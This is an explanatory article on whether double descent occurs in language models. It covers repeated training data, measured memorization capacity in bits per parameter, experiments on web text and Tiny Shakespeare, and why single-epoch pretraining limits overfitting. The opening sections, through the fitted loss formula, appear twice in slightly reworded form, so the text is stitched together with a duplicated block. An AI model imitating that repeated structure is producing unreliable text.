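# Double descent in language models: repeated training data, superposition and single-epoch pretraining

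## What is double descent, and how could it arise in a language model?

Double descent is a pattern in which a machine-learning model's error on data outside its training set falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again as the model grows. The peak lies near the size at which the model can first fit its training data almost perfectly. Researchers have produced the pattern many times in image classifiers and simple statistical models, but it is less clear whether it occurs in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The answer matters in practice because it bears on how much it harms a model to train it on the same text more than once.

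### Prediction, loss and epochs

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) puts one token at about 0.8 words of English. For each position in a text, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called parameters, so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. Most current language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens.

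The loss measures how wrong a prediction was. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, then

loss = −log p.

A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and a probability of one quarter gives a loss of 2 bits, or about 1.39 nats. Bits use logarithms to base 2 and nats use natural logarithms, so 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. Training loss is the average of this loss over the training text, and test loss is the average over text not used in training. When training loss keeps falling while test loss rises, the model is overfitting, which means it is learning details of its training text that do not carry over to other text.

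An epoch is one complete pass over a dataset. A model trained for four epochs on 100 billion tokens processes 400 billion tokens, of which only 100 billion are distinct. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, and it uses general text. In single-epoch pretraining, the model processes nearly every token once.

### The curve and its peak

Statistics textbooks teach that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows, because a model with too few parameters misses real structure in the data and one with too many fits noise in its training sample. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) argued that the U is only the left part of a longer curve, which it named "double descent". It found that test error falls again past the interpolation threshold, the point where the model first fits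 its training data almost perfectly, and typically drops below the bottom of the U.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)*, use polynomials to show why models do badly at the threshold. Their data points come from a cubic curve, with a little noise added to each. A straight line fits the points badly, and a cubic fits them well. Higher degrees match the original curve less and less closely, until the polynomial has just enough coefficients to pass through every point. Exactly one polynomial of that degree does so, and it swings wildly between the points because it has to fit the noise in all of them. At degree 1,000, infinitely many polynomials pass through the same points, and gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains neural networks, finds one that stays close to the original cubic.

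The second descent depends on which of the many solutions training finds. A reader of the blog post rescaled the polynomial's basis functions and got a high-degree fit that overfitted badly. Nakkiran and colleagues repeated the exercise and agreed, though they noted that the high-degree curve stayed fairly smooth apart from local spikes, while the curve near the threshold went wrong everywhere. The second descent therefore requires both a large enough model and a training procedure that tends towards simple solutions.

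Belkin and colleagues measured that tendency directly. They fitted ten points with random-feature models (networks whose first layer stays fixed at random values) and recorded the overall size of the coefficients, a rough measure of how contorted the fit is. It fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000. In a larger test, on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, test error peaked at 10,000 features, one per training image, where the model had no predictive ability. With more features, it did better than the best of the smaller models.

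Neither the curve nor the explanation was entirely new in 2018. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back decades, at least to work by Manfred Opper, and stresses that it also occurs in plain linear models. Belkin and colleagues suggested why so few people had noticed it. The peak can occupy a narrow range of model sizes, so a coarse sweep may miss it. Practitioners also tend to use early stopping, halting training once test error no longer improves, so their models may never reach the threshold.

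### Three ways to cross the threshold

Double descent can also occur when something other than model size varies. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind the blog post, distinguishes three forms according to what varies.

In the model-wise form, the data and the length of training stay fixed and the model grows. In the epoch-wise form, a single model trains for longer, and its test loss falls, rises around the time the model finishes fitting the training set, and falls again. The sample-wise form keeps the model fixed and enlarges the dataset. The model fits a small dataset easily, but test loss peaks when the dataset reaches a size the model can only just fit. More data can therefore make a model worse, and *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes the same effect in one of the simplest models in statistics. All three forms count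 as double descent only if test loss falls a second time, because a rise with no later fall is ordinary overfitting.

Nakkiran and colleagues described the forms of double descent with one quantity, effective model complexity. It is the largest number of training examples on which a given training procedure still gets its average training error below some small value ε. Making the model bigger or training it longer raises its effective complexity. They hypothesized that raising the complexity helps when it is well below or well above the actual number of examples, and may hurt when the two are about equal. They admitted that this hypothesis is loose, because they had no principled way to choose ε (they used 0.1) and did not define how far below counts as "well below".

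Their main evidence came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They trained a standard image network, ResNet18, at many widths for 4,000 epochs, often after giving a share of the training images random wrong labels. With 15% of the labels corrupted, CIFAR-10 showed a clear peak. With clean labels, CIFAR-10 showed only a plateau, but CIFAR-100 still showed a peak. The case is persuasive because extra training images, more label noise and random cropping, which all make a training set harder to fit, each shifted the peak towards larger models.

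### The translation experiments

In the 2019 work, Nakkiran and colleagues also trained six-layer transformers to translate, using 160,000 German-English sentence pairs from the IWSLT'14 dataset of TED talks and a sample of 200,000 English-French pairs from WMT'14. They varied the width of the network and trained each version for 80,000 steps. The loss measured next-token prediction, as in language models, except that the model also had the source sentence. On both datasets, test loss fell, rose and fell again as the models grew, even without deliberately corrupted labels.

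They then cut the German-English data to 4,000 and 18,000 samples. The larger set gave lower test loss at most model sizes, but fitting it required a larger model, so its test loss peaked at a larger model size. As a result, models of intermediate size had higher test loss when trained on 4.5 times as much data.

Two details limit what these experiments imply for language models. First, when Nakkiran and colleagues used early stopping to take each model at its best point in training, more samples always helped. Second, their summary table lists model-wise double descent for every transformer setting but epoch-wise double descent for none. The table has no epoch-wise case, in images or text, without added label noise. Repeating text means training for more epochs, so the 2019 results don't demonstrate the most relevant form of double descent for transformers.

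### What it means to fit a text

With image labels, the threshold is easy to recognize. A photograph of a frog has one correct label, and a classifier that has learned what frogs look like can give that label with near certainty, whether or not the photograph was in the training set. Belkin and colleagues estimated that the threshold should lie where the number of parameters is about equal to the number of training examples multiplied by the number of classes. Their small neural network, trained on 4,000 images of digits in ten classes, reached it at about 40,000 parameters.

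Text is different because nearly every stretch of fresh text contains information that the preceding text doesn't determine. For example, perfect knowledge of English isn't enough to predict the name that follows "She was born in the village of". The best possible prediction spreads its probability over many names, so some loss remains.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, give an estimate of how much. They trained six models of different sizes on filtered educational web pages, without deliberate repeats, and fitted the test loss L as a function of the compute C (the number of arithmetic operations in training):

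L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ × C^(−0.317).

The second term shrinks towards zero as compute grows, but the first does not. The first term is 2.365 nats, or about 3.4 bits per token, which is the uncertainty of a random choice among ten or eleven equally likely tokens. I would not rely on the exact figure.

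## What is double descent, and how could it arise in a language model?

Double descent is a pattern in which a machine-learning model's error on data outside its training set falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again as the model grows. The peak lies near the size at which the model can first fit its training data almost perfectly. Researchers have produced the pattern many times in image classifiers and simple statistical models, but it is less clear whether it occurs in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Knowing this would help developers judge how much it harms a model to train it on the same text more than once.

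### Prediction, loss and epochs

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words or fragments of words; Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, put one token at about 0.8 words of English. For each position in a text, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that really came next. Most current language models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens.

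The loss measures how wrong a prediction was. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, then

loss = −log p.

A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and a probability of one quarter gives a loss of 2 bits, or about 1.39 nats. (Bits use logarithms to base 2 and nats use natural logarithms, so 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.) Training loss is the average loss over the training text, and test loss is the average over text held out of training. When training loss keeps falling while test loss rises, the model is overfitting, meaning it is learning details of its training text that do not carry over to other text.

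An epoch is one complete pass over a dataset. A model trained for four epochs on 100 billion tokens processes 400 billion tokens, of which only 100 billion are distinct. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, and it uses general text. In single-epoch pretraining, the model trains on nearly every token once.

### The curve and its peak

Statistics textbooks teach that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows. A model with too few parameters misses real structure in the data, and one with too many fits the noise in its training sample, so the best size is in between. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, argued that the U is only the left part of a longer curve, which they named "double descent". They found that test error falls again once the model grows past the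 interpolation threshold, the point where it first fits its training data almost perfectly, and that it typically drops below the bottom of the U.

In *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) use polynomials to explain why models do so badly at the threshold. The polynomials are fitted to points from a cubic curve, with a little noise added to each point. A straight line fits badly and a cubic fits well. Higher degrees do increasingly worse, until the polynomial has just enough coefficients to pass through every point. Only one polynomial of that degree does so, and it swings wildly between the points because it has to fit all the noise. At degree 1,000, infinitely many polynomials pass through the same points, and gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains neural networks, finds one that stays close to the original cubic.

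Whether the second descent happens depends on which of the many solutions training picks. A reader of the blog post rescaled the polynomial's basis functions and got a high-degree fit that overfitted badly. Nakkiran and colleagues repeated the exercise and agreed, though they noted that the high-degree curve stayed fairly smooth apart from local spikes, while the curve near the threshold was wrong over a much wider range. The second descent therefore requires a training procedure that favours simple solutions, as well as a large model.

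Belkin and colleagues measured that tendency directly. They fitted ten points with random-feature models (networks whose first layer stays fixed at random values) and recorded the overall size of the coefficients, a rough measure of how contorted the fit is. It fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000. In a larger test on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, test error peaked at 10,000 features, one per training image, where the model could not classify new digits. With more features, it did better than the best of the smaller models.

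The curve was not entirely new in 2018. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back decades, at least to work by Manfred Opper, and stresses that it also occurs in linear models. Belkin and colleagues suggested reasons why so few people had noticed it. The peak can occupy a narrow range of model sizes, so a coarse sweep may miss it. Practitioners also tend to use early stopping, halting training once test error no longer improves, so their models may never reach the threshold.

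### Three ways to cross the threshold

*Deep Double Descent* by Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), the paper behind the blog post, distinguishes three forms of double descent by what is varied, and model size is only one of them.

In the model-wise form, the data and the length of training stay fixed while the model grows. In the epoch-wise form, a single model trains for longer, and its test loss falls, rises around the time it finishes fitting the training set, and falls again. In the sample-wise form, the model stays fixed while the dataset grows. The model easily fits a small dataset, but as examples are added, test loss peaks at the dataset size the model can only just fit. More data can therefore make a model worse, and *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes the same effect in one of the simplest models in statistics. In any of the three forms, if test loss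 rises and never falls again, that is ordinary overfitting rather than double descent.

Nakkiran and colleagues described the different forms of double descent with one quantity, effective model complexity, which is the largest number of training examples on which a given training procedure still gets its average training error down to some small value ε. A bigger model has a higher effective complexity, and so does the same model after more training. They hypothesized that raising the complexity lowers test error when it is well below or well above the actual number of examples, and may raise test error when the two are about equal. They admitted that this is loose, since they had no principled way to choose ε (they used 0.1) and no definition of how far "well below" has to be.

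Their main evidence came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They trained a standard image network, ResNet18, at many widths for 4,000 epochs, often after giving a share of the training images random wrong labels. With 15% of the labels corrupted, CIFAR-10 showed a clear peak. With clean labels, CIFAR-10 showed only a plateau, but CIFAR-100 still showed a peak. Extra training images, more label noise and random cropping all make a training set harder to fit, and the case is persuasive because each of them shifted the peak towards larger models.

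### The translation experiments

The same paper also includes translation experiments, which are closer to language modeling. Nakkiran and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on 160,000 German-English sentence pairs from IWSLT'14, a dataset of TED talks, and on a sample of 200,000 English-French pairs from WMT'14. They varied the width of the network and trained each version for 80,000 steps. Like language models, the transformers were trained to predict the next token, but they were also given the source sentence. On both datasets, with no added label noise, test loss fell, rose and fell again as the models got wider.

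They then cut the German-English data to 4,000 and 18,000 samples. The larger set generally gave lower test loss, but it also needed a larger model to fit it, so test loss peaked at a larger model size. As a result, models of intermediate size translated worse when trained on 4.5 times as much data.

Early stopping removed this last problem. When Nakkiran and colleagues took each model at its best point in training, more samples always helped. Their summary table records model-wise double descent for every transformer setting and epoch-wise double descent for none. It records no epoch-wise case, in images or in text, without added label noise. The epoch-wise form is the most relevant to repeated text, because repetition means training for longer on the same data, but the 2019 results don't demonstrate it in transformers.

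### What it means to fit a text

The threshold is easy to recognize with image labels. A photograph of a frog has one correct label, and a classifier that has learned what frogs look like can give that label with near certainty, whether or not the photograph was in the training set. Belkin and colleagues estimated that the threshold lies roughly where the number of parameters equals the number of training examples multiplied by the number of classes. Their small neural network, trained on 4,000 images of digits in ten classes, reached it at about 40,000 parameters.

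Fresh text, by contrast, always contains some information that nothing earlier in the text determines. After the words "She was born in the village of", even perfect knowledge of English is not enough to predict the village's name with certainty. The best possible prediction spreads its probability over many names, so some loss remains.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, give an estimate of how much. They trained six models of different sizes on filtered educational web pages, without deliberate repeats, and fitted the test loss L as a function of the compute C (the number of arithmetic operations in training):

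L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ × C^(−0.317).

As compute grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays at 2.365 nats per token. This is about 3.4 bits, the uncertainty of a random choice among ten or eleven equally likely tokens. The exact figure is shaky because it comes from fitting three constants to six training runs, and it would change with a different dataset or tokenizer. But some loss must remain for any text that is not wholly predictable.

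A training loss near zero therefore means that the model has stored its training text, because it gives almost full probability to every token, including village names. If the fitted floor is about right, this storage takes roughly 3.4 bits per token beyond what general knowledge of the language provides, or more than 400 megabytes for a billion tokens. The interpolation threshold then depends on capacity, the number of bits a model can store per parameter, which researchers have since tried to measure.

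In single-epoch pretraining, each token is new to the model, so the loss on it is in effect a test loss and the floor applies. With repetition, training loss can fall below that floor. Repetition can also create a threshold for just the repeated part of the data, because a model far too small to store a trillion tokens may have room for a million tokens that it processes a thousand times. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on mixtures of new and repeated text and found that test loss suffered most where training loss on the repeated text approached zero. Superposition, in which a layer of the network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, is one possible explanation for why storing a small pool of documents would worsen predictions about everything else.

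### Why developers repeat text

Studies of how language-model loss changes with scale generally do not show double descent. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) make this point in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* and suggest that early stopping and other restraints on training may explain its absence. The supply of data may also contribute. The usual scaling laws do not distinguish fresh tokens from repeated ones, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) observes, and they work well while new text is available.

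That condition is weakening. In the 2024 revision of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues put the largest training datasets at around 10 trillion tokens, growing about 2.4 times a year. They estimated the effective stock of public human text at roughly 400 trillion tokens, a figure they had enlarged to allow for training over several epochs, and projected that datasets would match it between 2026 and 2032. Chudnovsky and colleagues write that the high-quality public text for frontier models has already run out, but they cite earlier work for this and did not measure it.

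Training data can also run short long before developers have used the whole web. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) lists the common cases: a language with little written material, a specialized field, or a quality filter so strict that few documents pass. Some repetition is accidental, because deduplication software misses many copies, but much of it is deliberate. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports training the Loopie models for four epochs on about 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text, on the view that this can work better than a single pass over a larger, lower-quality corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a language model of that name, describes including several copies of the top 5% of web text and one copy of the rest.

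*K2-V2* (2025), on another model, sets the number of copies of each document by how often it already occurred in the raw data, on the theory that widely duplicated pages tend to be better. Documents with two to five duplicates got a weight of 3, and those with more than a thousand got a weight of 10. Web pages in that top group make up less than 0.01% of the mix, so they take up far less of a model's storage than four passes over 570 billion tokens.

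## Does double descent appear when a transformer can fit all its training text?

Double descent appears in part. When a transformer trains for long enough on a corpus it can store, its test loss rises, much as in the image experiments, but whether it falls again seems to depend on what the experimenter changes. Adding more text than the model can store lowers the loss. Making the model bigger lowered it for the translation models of Nakkiran and colleagues, but did little in the one experiment on plain prose described below.

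### Counting memorized bits

To find the interpolation threshold in text, researchers need to measure how much of the training set a model has stored. A model can sometimes reproduce a passage without having memorized it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a training document containing a request for 2¹⁰⁰ and the 31-digit answer. A model that outputs those digits may have memorized the document, or it may be able to do the arithmetic. They therefore split the information a model holds about a dataset into generalization, which is information about the process that produced the data, and unintended memorization, which is information about the particular sample.

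Write X for the data, Θ for the process behind it, Θ̂ for the trained model and H for entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. Then

unintended memorization = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂).

The first term is the uncertainty about the data that remains for someone who understands the process perfectly. The second is the uncertainty left when that person also has the trained model. The difference is the information the model adds that is specific to this sample.

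Entropy is an average over all the datasets the process could have produced, and an experimenter has only one dataset and one model. Morris and colleagues get round this with code lengths. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can turn any language model's predictions into a code in which a token of probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. The code length of a text is therefore its total loss in bits. They compare the trained model's probability for a text x, written p̂(x), with the probability p(x) from a reference model that stands in for the true process. Their approximations amount to

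memorized bits = log₂ max(p̂(x), p(x)) − log₂ p(x).

If the reference model needs 300 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 120, the trained model has memorized 180 bits of it. If the trained model needs more than 300, memorization counts as zero.

With real text, estimates of memorization depend on the reference model. A weak reference model makes memorization look larger than it is, because some of the trained model's advantage comes from ordinary knowledge of the language that the reference model lacks.

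### How much a parameter can hold

Morris and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using random strings, with each token drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. The first 63 tokens of such a string carry no information about the 64th, so the model has no pattern to learn and none of its performance comes from generalization. Each token takes exactly 11 bits to encode without memorization, or 704 bits for a 64-token string. If a trained model can encode the string in fewer bits, the difference is the amount it has memorized.

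Morris and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The models had one to eight layers and 100,000 to 20 million parameters. They trained each model for a million steps on batches of 2,048 strings and repeated each combination of model and dataset size with five random seeds. The models memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off at a ceiling roughly proportional to the parameter count. They defined a model's capacity as the most bits it memorized at any dataset size, which was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

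A second test used longer strings instead of more of them. With 4,096 strings, a model of about 660,000 parameters stored 0.7 million bits at 16 tokens per string and 1.4 million at 32, both close to the full content of the data. At 64 tokens it stored 2.3 million of the 2.9 million bits in the data, and quadrupling the length to 256 added only about 0.15 million.

The figure is an average over model shapes, which ranged from about 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision. It is also a lower bound, because gradient descent may not find the densest way to store a dataset. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers doubled the memory per parameter but raised the mean only about 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83, so numerical precision isn't the main limit on capacity.

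### The peak on web text

Morris and colleagues then replaced the random strings with 64-token sequences from FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages. They removed duplicates again after cutting up the pages, because otherwise 1–2% of the short sequences would have been copies of one another. They varied the dataset's size and compared it, in bits, with each model's measured capacity.

Test loss got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity and dropped quickly once the dataset exceeded it. The drop began at around 100,000 sequences, depending on the size of the model, which roughly matches a simple estimate. The largest eight-layer model in the capacity tests had 6.9 million parameters and stored about 25 million bits. The fit by Chudnovsky and colleagues gives a minimum of 3.4 bits per token for web text, and at that rate the model could store about 115,000 sequences.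 Small models with short contexts need more bits per token, so the real threshold should be somewhat lower.

This improves on the 2019 account, in which Nakkiran and colleagues had to define a model's effective complexity with an arbitrary cutoff for training error. Morris and colleagues measured capacity on random strings, then found that the double descent peak on ordinary text occurred near the same number of bits.

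It is less clear how much the fall beyond the peak shows. More data usually helps a language model, so a fall on large datasets is expected. The larger datasets were also repeated far less if the text runs kept the schedule of the random-string runs, as the description implies. That schedule has a million steps of 2,048 sequences, or about two billion presentations, so each sequence appears about 20,000 times in a dataset of 100,000 but only about 200 times in a dataset of ten million. The account also mostly covers the peak and the fall after it, with little about a first descent on very small datasets.

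Morris and colleagues also report double descent on random strings. No model can predict a new random string, so the lowest possible test loss is 11 bits per token, which is the loss from uniform guessing. A model that has memorized its training strings can do worse by making confident wrong predictions about new ones, and the second descent can only bring its loss back towards 11 bits. Some of the peak on real text may also come from overconfidence, since the loss on a token grows without limit as its predicted probability approaches zero.

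On web text, though, models generalized as they memorized less. When Morris and colleagues prompted models with the first 32 tokens of a training sequence, the models completed every sequence from the smallest datasets. The completion rate fell as the datasets grew, until it matched the rate for sequences the models had never trained on. By then the successful completions were mostly predictable text. A few sequences were still memorized, typically ones with rare tokens. One 20-million-parameter model could reproduce an entire Japanese sequence from a single token. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room for individual sequences has to share information between them, and that this sharing produces generalization.

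### Fifty passes over Shakespeare

In *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency*, Fraij and Dauncey (2025) trained 12-layer transformers of many widths on the same text for up to 50 epochs. The text was Tiny Shakespeare, about 40,000 lines from the plays, split into roughly 302,000 tokens for training and 36,000 for testing. Some of the transformers were ordinary autoregressive models, which predict the next token, and others were discrete diffusion models, which learn to restore randomly masked parts of a passage.

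The autoregressive models showed no peak in test loss for about the first 20 epochs. The best of them reached a test loss of 6.58 bits per token at epoch 18, with an embedding dimension (the width of the network's internal vectors) of 432. A peak appeared after 21 epochs at a dimension of around 400, so the worst width after long training was almost the same as the best width after short training. In the diffusion models, the peak appeared after 33 epochs at a dimension of around 600. Their best test loss was higher, at 7.08 bits per token, but this is an upper bound because their exact loss is impractical to compute.

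Test loss stayed high past the peak in both families. Fraij and Dauncey found no pronounced second descent, even with weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. When they used early stopping, taking each model at its best epoch, the rise disappeared and test loss levelled off as the models grew, so what they call "double descent" is ordinary overfitting.

Noisy labels make double descent stronger in image classifiers, so they suggest that the second descent is missing here because Tiny Shakespeare is clean and highly structured. This explanation seems doubtful for text, because unpredictable words already act as noise when a model is trained to fit the text exactly.

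Training time is a more likely explanation for the peak at an embedding dimension of 400. At that width, the layers of a standard 12-layer transformer have about 23 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary table. At 3.6 bits each, they could store 83 million bits, while the training text takes up only 4.7 million bits even uncompressed. If storage were the only limit, the threshold should lie at a dimension below 100, and nearly all of the larger models were far past that. But 50 epochs on such a small corpus is only about 2,500 training steps, compared with 80,000 in the translation experiments and a million in those of Morris and colleagues. The peak is probably at the smallest width at which a model can fit the text in that many steps.

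Other work supports this reading, because larger models also memorize faster. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that they need fewer presentations of a sequence and that large enough models can memorize one after a single presentation. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on random labels and found that the time to memorize a dataset depended mainly on f, the fraction of the model's capacity that the dataset would fill:

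epochs to memorize ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11 f).

By this formula, a dataset that fills 2% of capacity takes about 15 epochs and one that fills half of it takes about 3,100. The constants are specific to their models and training settings and would not apply to Shakespeare, but the steep rise in epochs shows why a model with spare capacity may still fail to fit its data in 50 epochs.

### Two directions away from the peak

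The web-text and Shakespeare results don't contradict each other, because they test different effects. Morris and colleagues kept the model fixed and added data, so past their peak in test loss the model is too small to store its training set. Fraij and Dauncey kept the data fixed and enlarged the model, so past their peak it has more than enough room. When test loss falls as data is added, it shows that a model generalizes when it cannot memorize everything. A fall as the model grows would show that a model can memorize everything and still generalize well, which is the surprising claim that made double descent famous.

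The two studies seem to agree about models large enough to memorize all their training data. Morris and colleagues' models did badly on new text when their datasets were small enough to memorize, and so did the larger Shakespeare models. Morris and colleagues also say that models performed very similarly on datasets small enough for all of them to memorize. They were discussing memorization, so this may not apply to test loss. If it does, extra parameters did not produce a second descent on web text either.

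Transformers can show double descent on other tasks. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) repeated the translation experiments and again found double descent as the models widened. It also measured how sharply the loss changes when a training input shifts slightly. This sharpness followed the same curve, which is consistent with the polynomial example, where the worst fits are also the most contorted.

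Epoch-wise double descent also occurs in transformers. *Grokking* (2022) trained small transformers on equations in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round like hours on a clock, and found that test loss rose and then fell again long after the models had fitted their training equations. In its main example, test accuracy began to improve only after about 1,000 times as many steps as the model had needed to fit the training set.

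An arithmetic equation has one right answer and a source sentence considerably limits its possible translations, but a line of Shakespeare leaves the next word much more open. Perhaps a model that memorizes prose has to store so many arbitrary details that making it larger never restores good predictions on new prose. The comparison can't establish this, because the translation models had a larger corpus and about 30 times as many training steps. In the 2022 version, they also trained with label smoothing, which discourages a model from giving any token a probability near 1 and so limits the penalty for confident mistakes. A Shakespeare experiment with the same precautions and a much longer training schedule would separate these explanations.

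### Why estimates of capacity differ

Bits per parameter is not a constant of nature, and published values differ by more than a factor of four.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models stored about 2 bits of facts per parameter. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and counted only the information in these facts. A birth city drawn from 200 possibilities contributes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, minus the trained model's remaining loss on it. One person's attributes total 47.6 bits. Models from 1 million to 500 million parameters reached about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, the figure fell to about 1.

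In the main dataset, the wording and order of the sentences changed with each presentation of a fact, so a model could be trained on a fact 1,000 times in less than one epoch. Capacity was slightly lower when the biographies were repeated word for word, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to the model using some of its capacity to memorize sentence structure. The varied wording also let models answer questions about the facts after further training, which word-for-word storage does not guarantee.

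The two estimates count different things, which partly explains the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. Every token of a random string is counted, but only the facts in a biography are, even though the model must also learn English sentences and how to find each fact from a name. Training length also matters, but longer training may not close the gap, because Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that a model would store much more if it saw each fact more than 1,000 times.

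Song and Ye adapted the random-data method of Morris and colleagues and measured far less storage, 0.785 bits per parameter from the slope of their fitted line and 0.830 when they forced the line through zero. Their models were tiny, with between about 5,500 and 21,000 parameters. Each example consisted of four random tokens and one random label, and only the label's 6.8 bits counted. A model has to tell the inputs apart to give the right labels, which presumably uses parameters without adding to the measured storage. Song and Ye also discouraged memorization with strong weight decay and a dropout rate of 0.2, which switched off a random fifth of the signals inside the feed-forward layers at each step. They did not isolate the effect of each choice, and they describe their values as storage achieved under their settings rather than as an upper limit.

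Measured capacity depends on the training budget, even when the method is close to that of Morris and colleagues. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applied a similar method to LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train without changing the original model. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, the adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter.

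| Study | What counts as stored | Size of model | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Every token of a random string | 100,000 to 20 million | About 3.6 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Training data, in added adapter weights | Base model of 2.2 million | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | 1 million to 500 million | About 2, or 1 with fewer presentations |
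| Song and Ye | One random label per example | 5,500 to 21,000 | 0.785 to 0.830 |

The best estimate for predicting where a threshold lies is the one whose data and training most resemble the case at hand. For word-for-word storage of heavily repeated text with light regularization, that is Morris and colleagues' 3.6 bits per parameter. The Shakespeare argument holds even at the lowest estimate in the table, 0.785 bits per parameter, because the layers of a model at the observed peak could still store nearly four times the uncompressed training text.

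### Rises and falls on single tokens

The average loss can hide double descent if the loss on some tokens rises and then falls while the loss on most tokens declines. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in OPT, a family of open language models. They used copies saved throughout training, from models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which rises and falls with the loss.

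Average perplexity on held-out text declined gradually in every model. Xia and colleagues then followed about 102,000 tokens from books and selected those whose perplexity rose after the first 10% of training in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. In the larger models, perplexity on the same tokens first rose and then fell. When they selected tokens whose perplexity rose in the 6.7-billion-parameter model, perplexity later fell only in the largest model.

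Xia and colleagues read this as larger models first overfitting the tokens and then generalizing. But the OPT models trained on 300 billion tokens, of which 180 billion were distinct, so they processed each distinct token fewer than two times on average. None of them came close to storing its training set, so crossing an interpolation threshold can't explain the pattern. Part of the pattern also comes from how the tokens were selected. If tokens are chosen because one model's predictions of them got worse, similar models' predictions are likely to get worse at a similar stage, so the informative part is the later improvement.

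Another result in the same paper suggests a more ordinary explanation. Xia and colleagues generated passages to which the smallest model assigned much higher probability than a large one did. The passages were mostly grammatical but made little sense. During training, the probability of such text at first rose for models of every size, then fell for the larger ones. A model that learns rough regularities before finer ones could get worse at predicting some tokens for a while, then recover, without memorizing anything. Xia and colleagues found no property shared by the tokens that models got worse at predicting, and leave open whether the cause lies in the data, the training objective or the optimization.

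## How far is single-epoch pretraining from the interpolation threshold?

Most current language models are far from the interpolation threshold. Their training text contains tens to thousands of times more unpredictable information than their weights can store. They also process nearly every token only once, which gives them little opportunity to overfit. Single-epoch training seems to have limited overfitting even in some older models that had room to store most or all of their data.

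### Why one pass leaves little room to overfit

At each training step, the training procedure measures the loss on a batch of text and then adjusts the weights to lower it. Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, works out what this loss measures when every batch is new. Write w for the weights just before the update. New text comes from the same source as the test text, and w does not depend on it, so

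average loss on a new batch, given w = test loss of w.

A batch may be easier or harder than usual, but these differences average out over many batches, so the batch loss is an unbiased estimate of test loss. With a small enough learning rate (the size of each adjustment), training moves towards a local minimum of the test loss itself.

The argument fails on the second pass because the weights already depend on the text. A model that minimizes its loss on a fixed set of examples gives all its probability to whatever followed each context in that set, so it becomes overconfident on new text.

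Test loss can still rise during a single pass, for instance if the learning rate is too high, but the loss on new batches then rises too. At a double descent peak, the model instead fits its training examples at the expense of other text, which is hard to do when each example contributes to only one update.

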